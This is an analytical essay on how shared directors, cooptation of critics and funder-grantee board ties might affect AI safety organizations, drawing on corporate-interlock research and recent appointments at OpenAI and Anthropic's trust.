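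Researchers can also mistake influence for a shared belief. In another of their simulations, people chose between two options by flipping a coin, then repeatedly copied a random neighbor. People of the same social type were more likely to be neighbors. One option became associated with one type, although type had no effect on anyone's choice, and in one run the association later reversed. Similarly, boards with many effective altruists could come to favor the same policy because they copied each other, even if nothing in effective altruism recommends it.

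Organizations may also behave alike because they share surroundings. Two labs that publish similar safety plans in the same month may both be responding to a new law. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate problem from homophily, and finds both nearly everywhere in social networks. According to the paper, researchers are unlikely to be able to measure every trait that might matter, since they would need unusually rich data and much control over how they collected it.

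Shalizi and Thomas are a little more hopeful. They argue that researchers can recover the effect of influence if they measure either the part of the hidden trait that drives behavior or the part that drives the formation of ties. Researchers could realistically measure the reasons for ties on AI safety boards, because there are few enough appointments to investigate one at a time. For example, Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI came with a grant from Open Philanthropy, so anyone crediting the seat with a change at OpenAI has to ask what effect the grant would have had without the seat.

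Another approach uses ties that cannot carry influence as a benchmark. Shalizi and Thomas mention a study by Felix Elwert and Christakis of the widowhood effect, the higher death rate of people whose spouse has died. Elwert and Christakis assumed that an ex-wife no longer influences a man but resembles him as much as his wife does, so any apparent effect of an ex-wife's death on him comes from selection. For boards, a comparable benchmark would be pairs of companies that will share a director in two years but don't yet, because the future director can't be the reason for any similarity in how they already behave.

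### Ties broken by accident

In the late 1970s, sociologists began to look at what companies did when an interlock ended by chance. If two companies shared a director to coordinate their business, they should want to replace the tie when that director died, whereas they would have no particular reason to replace it if the director had joined both boards for personal reasons. *Models of the Significance of Interlocking Corporate Directorates* (Koenig, Gogel and Sonquist, 1979) examined whether ties between the largest US companies were replaced after an outside director died. *Interpreting Corporate Interlocks from Broken Ties* (Palmer, 1983) considered both deaths and retirements. It tested the assumption, behind many claims about power in the American economy, that most interlocks help companies coordinate formally.

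Companies did not restore most of the broken ties. The University of Oregon outline concludes that the function of most interlocks is not specific to a particular pair of companies. This is good evidence that companies do not generally use shared directors as standing channels to each other, though a minority may.

The test has some gaps. Retirement is less accidental than death because companies can see it coming. When a banker on its board dies, a company may also appoint one from a different bank, which restores its access to finance but not the original tie. Stearns and Mizruchi (1986), in *Broken-tie reconstitution and the functions of interorganizational interlocks*, returned to the question of what broken ties reveal about the purposes of interlocks. The test also concerns what companies wanted from a tie, not what the tie did. For example, a company could pick up a new accounting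 practice from a director it had appointed for her reputation, then make no effort to replace her connection when she died.

Judging by the current rosters, nobody has rebuilt any of the eight ties that have ended between the AI labs' governing bodies and outside funders, nonprofits or research institutes. We can't conclude much from this, because those directors and trustees did not leave by accident. Toner and McCauley left OpenAI after a fight over its leadership. Christiano's departure from Anthropic's trust in 2024 is closer to an accident, because he left for a government job and not over anything between the trust and ARC, but it is only one case.

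Whether Karnofsky's tie to OpenAI's board was replaced depends on the definition of a replacement. He left the board in 2021, and Toner joined it the same year from CSET, a center that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch. Under a strict definition, the tie stayed broken. Toner might qualify as a replacement under a looser one, although the dates alone don't show that anyone intended her to replace him.

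### Deaths, mergers and new laws

More recent studies estimate the effects of interlocks using natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the ties of some organizations and not others, roughly at random. Ordinary comparisons are not enough because, as Poberejsky (2023) explains in *Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation*, the best directors receive the most invitations to join boards. A company whose directors sit on many boards may therefore do well because of their talent and not because of their ties.

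When a director shared by two companies dies, the tie ends at a time neither company chose. If one of the companies then changes its behavior, selection is an unlikely explanation. But the company has also lost the director's judgment and friendships. To help separate these losses from the loss of the tie, researchers can compare these deaths with those of directors who sat on only one board. Any extra effect from the deaths of the well-connected directors is more likely to come from their ties, though they may also have been more talented. Sudden deaths are rare, so the samples tend to be small.

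Mergers better separate the effect of the tie from the effect of the person. When one company buys another, the purchased company's board usually disappears, and other companies that shared a director with it lose that tie. The director stays on their boards with the same skills and most of the same friends. Poberejsky uses both mergers and deaths, and finds that interlocks raise returns only when they connect rivals. The method's weakness is that a merger also changes the market. If the purchased company was a competitor, the company that lost the tie now faces a different competitor, and its profits might have changed anyway.

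Changes in the law can end many ties at once, as when Italy banned interlocks in its financial sector in 2011. Researchers can then compare firms that had to give up shared directors with similar firms that had none. If fees fall by 5% at the previously tied firms and by 3% at the others, the estimated effect of the ban is 2 percentage points. This assumes that fees would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the ban. The assumption might not hold, because such laws often follow a crisis or a scandal, as the Clayton Act did, and customers and regulators may already have been pressing the tied firms to change more than the others. The estimate also includes the effect of anything the firms did to get around the ban, such as inviting the former director to meetings as an observer.

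New ties are harder to study than broken ones because somebody chose to create them. Gopalan tracks the same companies over time, which accounts for lasting differences between them, but a company might still recruit a well-connected director just as its prospects are improving. Indirect ties are less open to this objection because they can appear when a third company appoints someone, without any decision by the two competitors that become connected.

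Even the best of these designs measures only the effect of the ties that the event created or destroyed. Mergers mostly destroy ties in industries where companies often buy each other, and directors who die in office tend to be old. The effect could be larger or smaller among charities with young boards.

### Carrying a finding over to AI safety boards

Three conditions have to hold before a finding about large companies says much about the boards around AI safety.

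A finding about shared directors carries over to an AI safety institution only if the circumstances that made the mechanism work are present there. No outsider can buy a charity's shares, so a finding about takeover defenses has no direct counterpart at METR or Redwood Research. Research on companies that give board seats to those they depend on for money fits a nonprofit with one large funder much better than a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The finding also has to concern a decision that the institution's board makes, since most of the effects in Mizruchi's review were on board decisions. Releasing an AI model may qualify at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but a research team's daily choices probably do not.

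These circumstances can disappear even within the same country. Chu and Davis report that more than 90 people sat on five or more major US corporate boards in 1974, but by 2012 only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500. They found that after the network thinned, ties to earlier adopters no longer explained how practices spread. A result from the 1980s may not hold for large companies today, let alone for AI nonprofits.

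The effect also has to be large enough to detect in very few organizations. A study would need about 135 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 50% and 33% in the example above, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The full count of AI organizations is nine. Suppose five of them have a tie to an adopter of some policy and four do not. If all five adopt and none of the four do, the probability of such a split by chance is 1 in 126, though selection could also produce it. With just one exception on each side, the probability of a split at least that lopsided rises to 1 in 6.

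In a group this small, documents are more useful than statistics. Minutes, emails and sworn testimony can show that a director proposed a policy, where the director got it, and whether the board was already considering it. They can support a claim about one decision at one organization, but not an estimate of the average effect of shared directors.

Finally, for a shared director to make a difference, there must be no stronger channel that would have the same effect without one. Haunschild and Beckman (1998), in *When Do Interlocks Matter?*, reasoned that if interlocks matter because they carry information, they should matter less to companies that can get information elsewhere. They tested this on corporate acquisitions, using three other sources of information. Two weakened the effect of interlocks, including the chief executive's membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of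 the heads of large US companies. The third strengthened it, so other channels don't always make a shared director redundant.

Friendship alone can affect how businesses behave. Cronin cites research finding that social ties between competing hotels were associated with higher revenue per room, apparently because the hotels informally shared the market. People in AI safety have many connections besides shared directors. They move between the same employers, apply to the same funders, marry one another, and discuss each other's work on public forums such as LessWrong. If a safety idea reaches a lab whose director also sits on a nonprofit's board, it could easily have arrived through one of these other connections first.

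Votes and access to confidential board papers are much harder to replace, so findings about how directors use them meet this condition more easily than findings about how ideas spread. In 2023, anyone in Toner's or McCauley's circle could have urged OpenAI to dismiss Altman, but only the directors could vote to dismiss him.

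## Cooptation: giving critics a seat

According to a theory from the 1940s, organizations often bring potential opponents into their leadership to make them less of a threat, which sociologists call cooptation. If the theory is right, votes like Toner's and McCauley's should be unusual.

Philip Selznick developed the idea of cooptation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the definition of cooptation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence.

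The TVA needed the cooperation of the valley's agricultural colleges and farm organizations, which could have blocked its work. It adopted a "grass roots" policy of working through existing local institutions, and it gave the agricultural interests a large say in its farm programs. By Selznick's account, the TVA won their support, but they turned it against other federal farm agencies and got it to abandon plans to keep much of the land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

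Selznick distinguished between sharing power and sharing only its appearance. In formal cooptation, an organization that wants to look legitimate, or needs local people to help run its programs, gives outsiders titles, committee places and some of the responsibility, but makes the decisions itself. In informal cooptation, it gives real influence to a particular group that is strong enough to hurt it. This usually happens quietly, since an agency that claims to serve everyone doesn't want to advertise a deal with one group. The valley's farmers' associations mostly got the formal kind, and the agricultural colleges got the informal kind.

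Later writers often use "cooptation" only for the empty version, in which critics gain nothing. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe it as absorbing contenders without giving them any new advantages. The contenders then no longer look independent and lose their political relevance. Selznick's best-known finding was nearly the reverse, that the TVA itself changed. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, challenges his account. It explains those years with a conflict model and counts "ruthless domination" among the critical events.

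In his work on the Communist Party, Selznick used a similar word, co-option, differently, to mean that existing leaders choose new ones from candidates they have already vetted. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, which is closer to co-option than to cooptation because it doesn't have to involve an opponent.

### Who wants the tie

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built cooptation into a general theory, resource dependence, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). The theory holds that organizations form ties, including board ties, to manage their reliance on those who control what they need. As Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* explains it, an uncertain environment affects who has power inside an organization, those people affect who becomes an executive, and the executives decide what the organization does. Pfeffer and Salancik expected an outsider who joined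 a board to start caring about the organization's problems, speak well of it to others and try to help it.

In an early test of the theory, *Size and Composition of Corporate Boards of Directors* (1972), Pfeffer analyzed 80 nonfinancial corporations and found that board size and the mix of insiders and outsiders varied with a company's circumstances, such as its need for outside capital. Companies whose mix was further from what their circumstances predicted tended to do worse than others in their industry. These results fit the theory, but they come from comparing companies at roughly one point in time, so they have the weaknesses that Cronin described.

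*A Longitudinal Study of the Formation of Interlocking Directorates* (Mizruchi and Stearns, 1988) followed 22 large American industrial companies from 1956 to 1983 and found that they tended to appoint directors from financial institutions after their solvency and profits had begun to decline. The study can't settle whether the companies wanted to win over the banks, which would be cooptation, or the banks wanted to monitor their loans. Loan terms would help to distinguish the two, since a coopted bank should become more lenient than what it knows about the company justifies.

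Resource dependence theory mostly explains why the needier party wants a tie, and explains less about why the other party would agree. In *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) complained that the theory had become more of an "appealing metaphor" than a basis for testable research, and they split dependence into two quantities. Mutual dependence is the sum of each party's dependence on the other, and power imbalance is the difference.

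For example, suppose a parts maker sells 60% of its output to one carmaker, which gets only 5% of its parts from that parts maker. In percentage points, their mutual dependence is 65 and the imbalance is 55. The parts maker would want to bind the carmaker to it, but the carmaker can already dictate prices and would lose that advantage in a merger. If the carmaker also got 60% of its parts from the parts maker, mutual dependence would be 120 and the imbalance zero, and both would have a reason to combine.

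Casciaro and Piskorski tested this on mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarize the argument, both give a company a motive to absorb its partner, but mutual dependence helps a weaker company overcome the stronger one's resistance.

A stronger party should resist a board seat less than a merger, because a seat binds the parties much less. The logic still suggests that the critics a lab would most like to coopt are the least likely to accept. A regulator that can block a product has little to gain from a seat on the maker's board, while a small nonprofit with no other route to influence has a lot to gain. But seats go to people, not organizations, so an adviser to a government agency may want one for the prestige and the vote even if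 the agency gets nothing from it.

### The argument in four steps

The claim that a seat tames a critic needs all of these premises:

1. The critic can harm the organization from outside.
2. The seat gives the critic a stake, meaning something to lose.
3. The stake changes what the critic does.
4. The change is not simply what anyone would do after seeing the information that directors see.

An organization has no reason to share real power with a critic who can't hurt it, though it may still want to use the critic's name. In formal cooptation, the danger comes from a skeptical public, and the critic is useful because the public trusts them. The easiest way to check whether a critic could hurt the organization is to ask what they could have done without the seat, such as publish damaging test results, testify, or persuade researchers not to work at a lab.

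The stake can be pay, prestige, access, friendships with other directors or the wish to avoid social penalties for dissent. A director also legally owes the organization loyalty and usually has to keep its business confidential, so a critic who joins the board may stop criticizing the organization in public without having changed their mind. An unpaid member of a loose association has much less at stake.

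It is harder to show that the stake changes conduct, because organizations choose which critics to invite. Suppose a lab has ten moderate critics, eight of whom would defend its next decision even without a seat, and ten hostile critics, two of whom would. If the lab seats five of the moderates and the seats have no effect, we'd expect four of those five (80%) to defend the decision, compared with six of the other fifteen critics (40%). A fair test compares seated critics' positions with the ones they held earlier and with those of equally moderate critics who got no offer.

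The best evidence for this premise comes from rural China. Using case studies, an original experiment and national data, the political scientist Daniel Mattingly found that when local notables joined formal political bodies, they helped the state take land and enforce family planning policy, and collective action became less likely. But a village government can coerce people in ways that an AI lab can't. Critics of AI labs also lack the power over one another that notables have over villagers, so if one critic joins a board, the rest can keep writing.

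The hardest alternative to cooptation to rule out is that the director learned something new. A new director who reads a lab's internal safety tests might reasonably conclude that its models are less dangerous than they looked from outside, or more so. A lab could test for this by showing the same results to a similar critic who has no seat and seeing whether that person's views change as much. If the director's views also change on questions where internal papers don't help, such as whether governments should regulate AI, that would suggest cooptation. A director persuaded by the evidence should keep the new opinion after leaving the board, though old loyalties might also last.

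#### What else can look like cooptation

A representative speaks for a group that can choose and replace them. A union's delegate on a company's board may moderate their demands, but the union's members can send someone else next time. No outside group elected Christiano to OpenAI's board or Cuéllar to Anthropic's trust.

Representatives can also have their own ties to the organizations they are supposed to question. The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined how many of these representatives were active in advocacy groups with industry funding. The FDA has paid less attention to these conflicts than to those of its scientific advisers. Drug companies didn't choose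 the representatives, so any influence would have to come through their other connections.

Hiring a critic differs from coopting one because an employee takes instructions and nobody expects them to be independent. A critic who takes a job at a lab visibly stops being an outside check, whereas the status of one who joins an oversight body is more ambiguous, because the organization can keep describing them as independent.

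Finally, a critic may go quiet because the lab has adopted the safety measure that the new director had been demanding. This is close to what Selznick found at the TVA, which changed its policies to win the newcomers' support. Someone who counts only critical statements can't tell whether a critic has won or been coopted, so the comparison also has to include the lab's policies.

### What happened to other critics

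The largest body of evidence on critics' boards concerns patient-advocacy groups, nonprofits that campaign for people with a particular disease. They lobby on drug approvals and insurance coverage, and they are well placed to criticize drug prices. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 large American groups, each with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million.

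At least 37 of the groups (36%) had a current executive of a drug, device or biotechnology company on the board. Counting former executives raised the share to 39%, and in 12% of the groups a current executive held a leadership position such as chair. These are minimums, because 27 groups gave no information about their directors' employers. If all 27 also had a current industry executive on the board, the 36% would rise to 62%.

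Industry funding was even more common than shared leaders, with 86 of the 104 groups (83%) reporting it. Only 59 gave any amounts. Of those, 23 received at least $1 million a year from industry, and 11 got at least a tenth of their revenue from it. McCoy told KFF Health News, in *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*, that the patient's voice "is speaking with a pharma accent". Just 12 groups had published a policy on conflicts between their mission and their corporate partners.

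A later count, from a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported by ClearHealthCosts (2023), was even higher. Of the 50 patient groups with the highest revenue, 37 (74%) had directors with current or past industry ties. At 11 of them, the executive director or chief executive had such ties. The higher figures don't necessarily mean ties had become more common, because the letter counted any past or current tie and covered only the biggest groups.

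In these cases an executive from the criticized industry sits on the critic's board, whereas in cooptation the critic usually sits on the company's. A patient group might invite the executive in the hope of donations, in which case the group would be coopting the company. The company might also welcome the seat as a way to influence the group. Funders who sit on the boards of nonprofits they fund raise the same problem. McCoy and colleagues measured how common the industry ties were but didn't test whether they changed the groups' behavior.

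Other research has looked at behavior, but in relation to funding. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites a systematic review that found four studies of patient groups' positions on highly controversial issues. In those studies, industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. The article also notes that companies are more likely to fund groups that already share their priorities, so selection could explain some or all of the agreement.

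In a 2017 survey described in The Hospitalist, only 22 of the 289 patient group leaders who responded (8%) said they felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. Even if all 22 led groups with industry funding, they would be only 13% of the 165 leaders who reported such funding. Most of these groups were small, with median revenue of nearly $300,000. The result suggests that overt pressure is rare, but it is weaker evidence against cooptation, which works best on people who don't feel any pressure. It also fits *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a review that found most patient groups don't depend financially on industry; the concern about cooptation centers on the few that do.

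Researchers have counted the industry executives on groups' boards and have measured groups' conduct, but they have not isolated the effect of the board seats on that conduct. A better study would track what a group says about drug prices before and after an executive joins its board, and compare it with groups that have the same funding but no executive on the board.

Research on environmental groups has a similar limitation. Andrew Hoffman's *Shades of Green* (2009) mapped the ties between American environmental groups and companies. It distinguished "dark greens", which confront companies from outside, from "bright greens", which work with them. Such a map can help identify groups that depend on one industry, but it can't show whether working with companies made bright greens more willing to compromise, because they may have been more willing from the start.

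#### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

A critic can also accept a seat, decide it isn't worth keeping, and leave. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, in 2016 to discuss the responsible use of AI. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. Access Now, a digital rights organization, resigned that October after about a year. It wrote in its letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. It had also concluded that the Partnership's work was incompatible with its call for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

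Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, defended it in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. She said that changing industry practice takes a long time and that companies had already made some incremental changes, including Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she declined to name the companies, which makes that claim hard to check.

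If Access Now was right, the Partnership came close to formal cooptation, because members lent their names to a body in which they had little influence. But membership doesn't seem to have silenced them. VentureBeat noted that the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all belonged to the Partnership while they led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of the technology, were also members. Members had little at stake, and Access Now lost little by leaving. Here the second premise fails, and the predicted change in conduct doesn't appear.

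Outsiders may worry about how an organization uses its critics' names even when the critics are content. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter* (July 2020) addressed five members of the Facebook Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions. The signatories wanted the members to demand real authority for the board immediately or publicly step down. They treated the threat of resignation as the members' main source of power, and that power is greatest when the organization needs the members' reputations.

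### Christiano joins OpenAI's overseers

When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026, it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. It thus presented the appointment as giving a seat to a critic of the industry, though he had once worked at OpenAI.

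News reports differed on which board seats he received. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the Foundation says he is only an observer at the company. The Foundation's account is probably more reliable because it made the appointment. Axios also wrote that he "served" as an adviser to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the Foundation describes that job as current.

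He has an observer's seat at the company, a vote on the Foundation's board, and a place on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The observer's seat alone would be a good example of formal cooptation. The favorable reading is that OpenAI gave a technically expert critic access to its plans and a share of real authority over them. A more mundane explanation for the timing is that OpenAI had promised a second nonprofit-only director.

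On the critical reading, OpenAI benefits from Christiano's reputation while he becomes less able to criticize it. He is one of eleven directors, so the others can outvote him. As a director he will learn things he can't discuss publicly, and people may take his presence as a sign that OpenAI's safeguards are adequate.

Christiano's recusal from model evaluations at the government center is a further problem, regardless of his character. It covers every company's models, so the center, whose job is to test them, can no longer use one of its senior technical advisers for that work. OpenAI would benefit from this even if Christiano never softened an opinion and nobody at OpenAI intended it.

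We can't tell from silence about OpenAI which reading is right, because confidentiality would keep him quiet either way. His statements on matters he remains free to discuss are better evidence. If he became more relaxed about the industry's safeguards in general, without giving reasons that outsiders could assess, that would favor the critical reading. If he kept criticizing every other lab at the same pace but stopped criticizing OpenAI, that would also favor it, but only weakly.

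The committee's decisions would be better evidence. If it delayed a release or imposed an expensive condition, and the record showed that Christiano had pushed for it, the appointment would look like a critic changing the organization. A year in which the committee approved everything would be harder to interpret, since the models might have been safe enough to release. If he lost an important argument, the test would be whether he resigned and explained why, as far as his duties allowed. Outsiders could judge much sooner if the committee published its reasons and any dissents.

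### Cuéllar leaves the trust for the company

Cuéllar was more an overseer of Anthropic than a critic. When he joined the LTBT in January 2026, he praised the company's leaders for thinking seriously about how their work would affect society. He did have standing outside the company, having co-led California's working group on frontier AI models and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large charitable funder (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees consult the company when they select a new member, according to the same announcement.

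Kahn reports that seven months later he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Hiring someone is in one respect cleaner than giving them a seat, because he gave up his role as an overseer and nobody will mistake an executive for an independent trustee. He also brings experience as a judge and from three presidential administrations to a company that deals with many governments. A supporter of the trust could be pleased that someone who had accepted its mission moved into management.

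The worry is about the months before Cuéllar left, because a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please the people who could offer it. A rule against owning the company's stock doesn't remove that reason. The other trustees have also now seen that such a move is possible. Of the five people who have left the trust so far, only Cuéllar is known to have gone to work for Anthropic. In January he planned to return to Stanford that summer to run a research center and a scholarship program, which makes it less likely that he joined the trust with a company job in mind.

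Cuéllar's public support for Anthropic from now on is no evidence for either reading, because supporting the company is part of his job. The date he and Anthropic first discussed the post matters much more. During his term, the trust elected Narasimhan to the board and left Kreps's old seat empty. If the talks began only after such decisions, or if he stepped aside from trust business once the talks started, the favorable reading would be much stronger. If he was negotiating for a job while helping to decide who would supervise his future employer, the critical reading would be hard to avoid. The empty seat alone is weak evidence against him, since the remaining trustees didn't hurry to fill it after he left.

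The trust's later conduct will also be informative. Its members could require a waiting period of a year or two before a former trustee can work for Anthropic, which would hardly inconvenience the company if Cuéllar's move was a one-off. If several more trustees took senior jobs there without such a rule, it would be reasonable to suspect that the prospect of a job was influencing trustees' conduct while they were still supposed to be independent.

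## When funders and grantees share directors

Grants, like job offers, can influence an overseer. They matter most to nonprofits, whose boards differ from company boards. A company's directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out. A nonprofit has no owners, and at many nonprofits the sitting directors choose new directors. Most nonprofit directors are unpaid, and many boards expect them to donate money or raise it from people they know.

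Nonprofits also depend on donors who don't use their services. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman (1989), in *Mimetic Processes Within an Interorganizational Field*, describe the uncertainty this causes on both sides. Donors learn slowly, if at all, whether their money did any good. Nonprofits know what their clients want but find it harder to learn what donors will fund. Both therefore have reason to rely on people they already know.

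Resource dependence theory predicts that a nonprofit will want its donors on the board. *The Differential Effect of Location on Interlocking Boards and Rewards* (Paarlberg, Hannibal and McGinnis, 2017) reports that foundations supply only about 15% of American nonprofits' revenue. But a research group with nothing to sell may get nearly all its money from one or two foundations.

US law generally allows a foundation to share directors with the charities it funds. The Council on Foundations' *Sharing Board Members With Grantees* explains that a grant to a public charity doesn't count as self-dealing merely because the two share a director. Many foundations still require that director to abstain from voting on the grant, but the other directors know they are voting on a colleague's charity.

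### Does the tie bring the money?

Galaskiewicz and Wasserman studied gifts from 75 companies to 198 nonprofits around Minneapolis and St. Paul. They asked the nonprofits how much each company had given in 1980 and in 1984. They also mapped ties at the start of the period: which companies' giving officers (the staff who handle donations) knew each other, which chief executives belonged to the same boards or clubs, and which nonprofits shared directors. They then tested whether these ties predicted the 1984 gifts across all 14,850 company-nonprofit pairs, after accounting for the 1980 gift and the company's profits.

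Companies tended to give more to a nonprofit if their giving officers knew officers at other companies that already funded it. Ties between chief executives had a similar effect. A nonprofit also tended to receive more from a company if its directors sat on the boards of other nonprofits the company had funded. The opinions of a giving officer's acquaintances about a nonprofit mattered much less than whether their companies had given it money. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman concluded that companies faced with uncertainty copied those they knew and trusted.

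Shared directors helped only with gifts below $31,000, and only when the company had previously given the nonprofit little or nothing, since a company that already knew a nonprofit had less need to follow a friend's example.

The ties came before the 1984 gifts, so those gifts can't have created them. But a well-run, prestigious nonprofit could attract both well-connected directors and larger donations, and the analysis left out nonprofits' size, professionalism and the prestige of their boards. The shared directors also linked grantees to each other, not to their donors. In *An urban grants economy revisited*, Galaskiewicz later compared giving in the same cities in 1979–81 and 1987–89. He found no support for the idea that chief executives' social networks had come to matter less.

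Esparza and Jeon (2013), in *Interlocking Boards of Trustees and Grant Acquisition Among Homeless Service Organizations*, allowed more time between the board ties and the grants. They used the interlocks of 523 nonprofits in 1999 and 2003 to predict which groups would win first-time grants in 2006. Their findings suggest that interlocks give nonprofits access to useful information. Looking only at first-time grants helps rule out the possibility that a funder gave money first and then took a board seat. Ambition could still be a common cause, since a shelter that plans to expand may recruit better-connected trustees and apply for more grants within the same few years.

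Ties between nonprofits and foundations are closer to the case of a funder sharing a director with its grantee. *Network Connections and Competitively Awarded Funding* (Faulk, Willems and colleagues, 2016) included such ties in a study of 402 nonprofits and 68 foundations in one metropolitan area. Better-connected nonprofits, and those with ties to high-status organizations, were more successful at winning foundation grants. But the paper also describes a nonprofit's network, characteristics and performance as affecting one another. Winning grants may therefore help a nonprofit recruit the directors who then appear to explain its success.

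Paarlberg, Hannibal and McGinnis Johnson (2020), in *Examining the mediating influence of interlocking board networks on grant making*, studied public foundations, which raise money from many donors instead of relying on an endowment. Board networks mediate grantmaking if a trait of a nonprofit affects its ties, and the ties then affect its grants. Their 2017 paper applied this idea to race, using United Ways, community foundations and Jewish foundations in two American cities. They expected minority-led nonprofits to have weaker networks and also to gain less from the ties they had. Recruiting better-connected directors should narrow the gap in grants if only the first is true, but it would help less if the second is also true. A mediation analysis assumes that the ties came before the money, so it can't by itself establish that they did.

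The strongest evidence that a board seat can bring money comes from charities with members of Congress on their boards. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that such a charity was more than four times as likely as others to receive grants from a corporate foundation, after accounting for its state, size and sector. That difference could reflect politicians' preference for popular charities. But a company's foundation was also more likely to give to a charity when the politician on the charity's board sat on committees the company was lobbying. This held when the researchers compared the same foundation and charity over time and allowed for changes in the charity's general popularity.

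In these cases, the charity gained because donors wanted something from its director. For example, in 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity founded by Congressman Joe Baca, who sat on the Financial Services Committee while Walmart was fighting credit card companies over fees. An AI safety nonprofit with an influential official on its board might attract donations for the same reason, even if the official never asked for any.

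### Influence without a seat

A donor can also influence a nonprofit without joining its board. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a new rule. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined comments made between 2003 and 2016 by 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received money from corporate foundations. A company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule in a given year if the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before. The increase was 0.133 percentage points, or 76% of the average rate of 0.175% a year across all pairs.

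Selection explains most of the raw pattern. Pairs with a recent gift were 1.167 percentage points more likely than other pairs to comment on the same rule, but the difference fell to 0.133 points when Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair only with itself in other years. Nearly nine-tenths of the gap therefore came from lasting differences between pairs. For example, a drug company and a health charity will both comment on drug rules whether or not one funds the other.

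The 76% figure can also make the effect on a typical grantee seem larger than it is. Pairs with a recent gift commented on the same rule in roughly 1.3% of years, and the gift is estimated to account for only about a tenth of that. This estimate might be too low, though, because a company that gives every year has no year without a gift to compare against.

The timing suggests some influence. In the strictest version of the analysis, gifts made the year after the comments had no association with commenting on the same rule, so companies don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits afterwards. The nonprofit's comments were also slightly closer to the company's after a recent gift, by 4.7% of a standard deviation. Comparing each pair only with itself gave 6.1%, but that estimate is imprecise and meets only the lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance.

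Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or a company may fund nonprofits that already agree with it about a coming rule so that they can comment. The second explanation reflects better on the nonprofits, but in both cases a regulator may mistake the company's funded ally for an independent commenter. The agencies' explanations of their final rules were more similar to a company's comments when the company's recent grantees had also commented.

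One of the study's examples fits the first explanation better. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of the gift, the association began to describe the evidence as "unclear". But we can't tell from a single case what the dentists would have written without the money. The study recorded gifts but not board seats, so some of the 892 companies may also have shared directors with their grantees.

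#### Funding for the civil rights movement

A funder can also change a field without changing anyone's opinion. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) combined newspaper records of civil rights protests with data on funding for the movement's organizations. They asked whether elite funders had coopted the movement or channeled it. Funders channel a movement by paying for only some kinds of work, which then grow.

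*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, summarizes Jenkins and Eckert's finding that protest came before outside funding, so foundations didn't start the movement. Jenkins and Eckert argued that foundations then steered it towards professional, moderate organizations. The slides also cover evidence that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates, which suggests that some donors funded moderates in response to the radicals.

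Funders can have this influence without a seat on a grantee's board. A foundation that pays for lawsuits and not for marches will increase the number of lawsuits, even if every grantee keeps its views. It is hard to tell how much of the change the money caused, since a movement that had just won major civil rights laws might have turned to professional legal work anyway. Coefficient Giving has the same kind of power over AI safety research whenever it chooses which projects to fund.

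### What a shared director adds

A funder without a board seat can set conditions, ask for reports and refuse to renew the grant, but it may learn about an important decision only after the grantee has made it. A director sees the board papers beforehand, can question the chief executive and has a vote.

The value of that vote depends on how much the grantee needs the money. If a foundation provides 60% of a nonprofit's budget, the risk of losing the grant already gives managers a strong reason to listen, so a seat may add little. If it provides only 5%, managers can more easily do without the grant, and a seat may be the funder's main source of influence.

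The seat has drawbacks for the funder too. Its representative usually can't pass on the grantee's confidential information. The public may associate the funder with decisions that its representative voted against. If the funder has an abstention rule, the person who knows the grantee best may not be able to vote on renewing the grant.

### Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy gave the expected benefits of this partnership as its main reason for the grant, ahead of the work the money would support.

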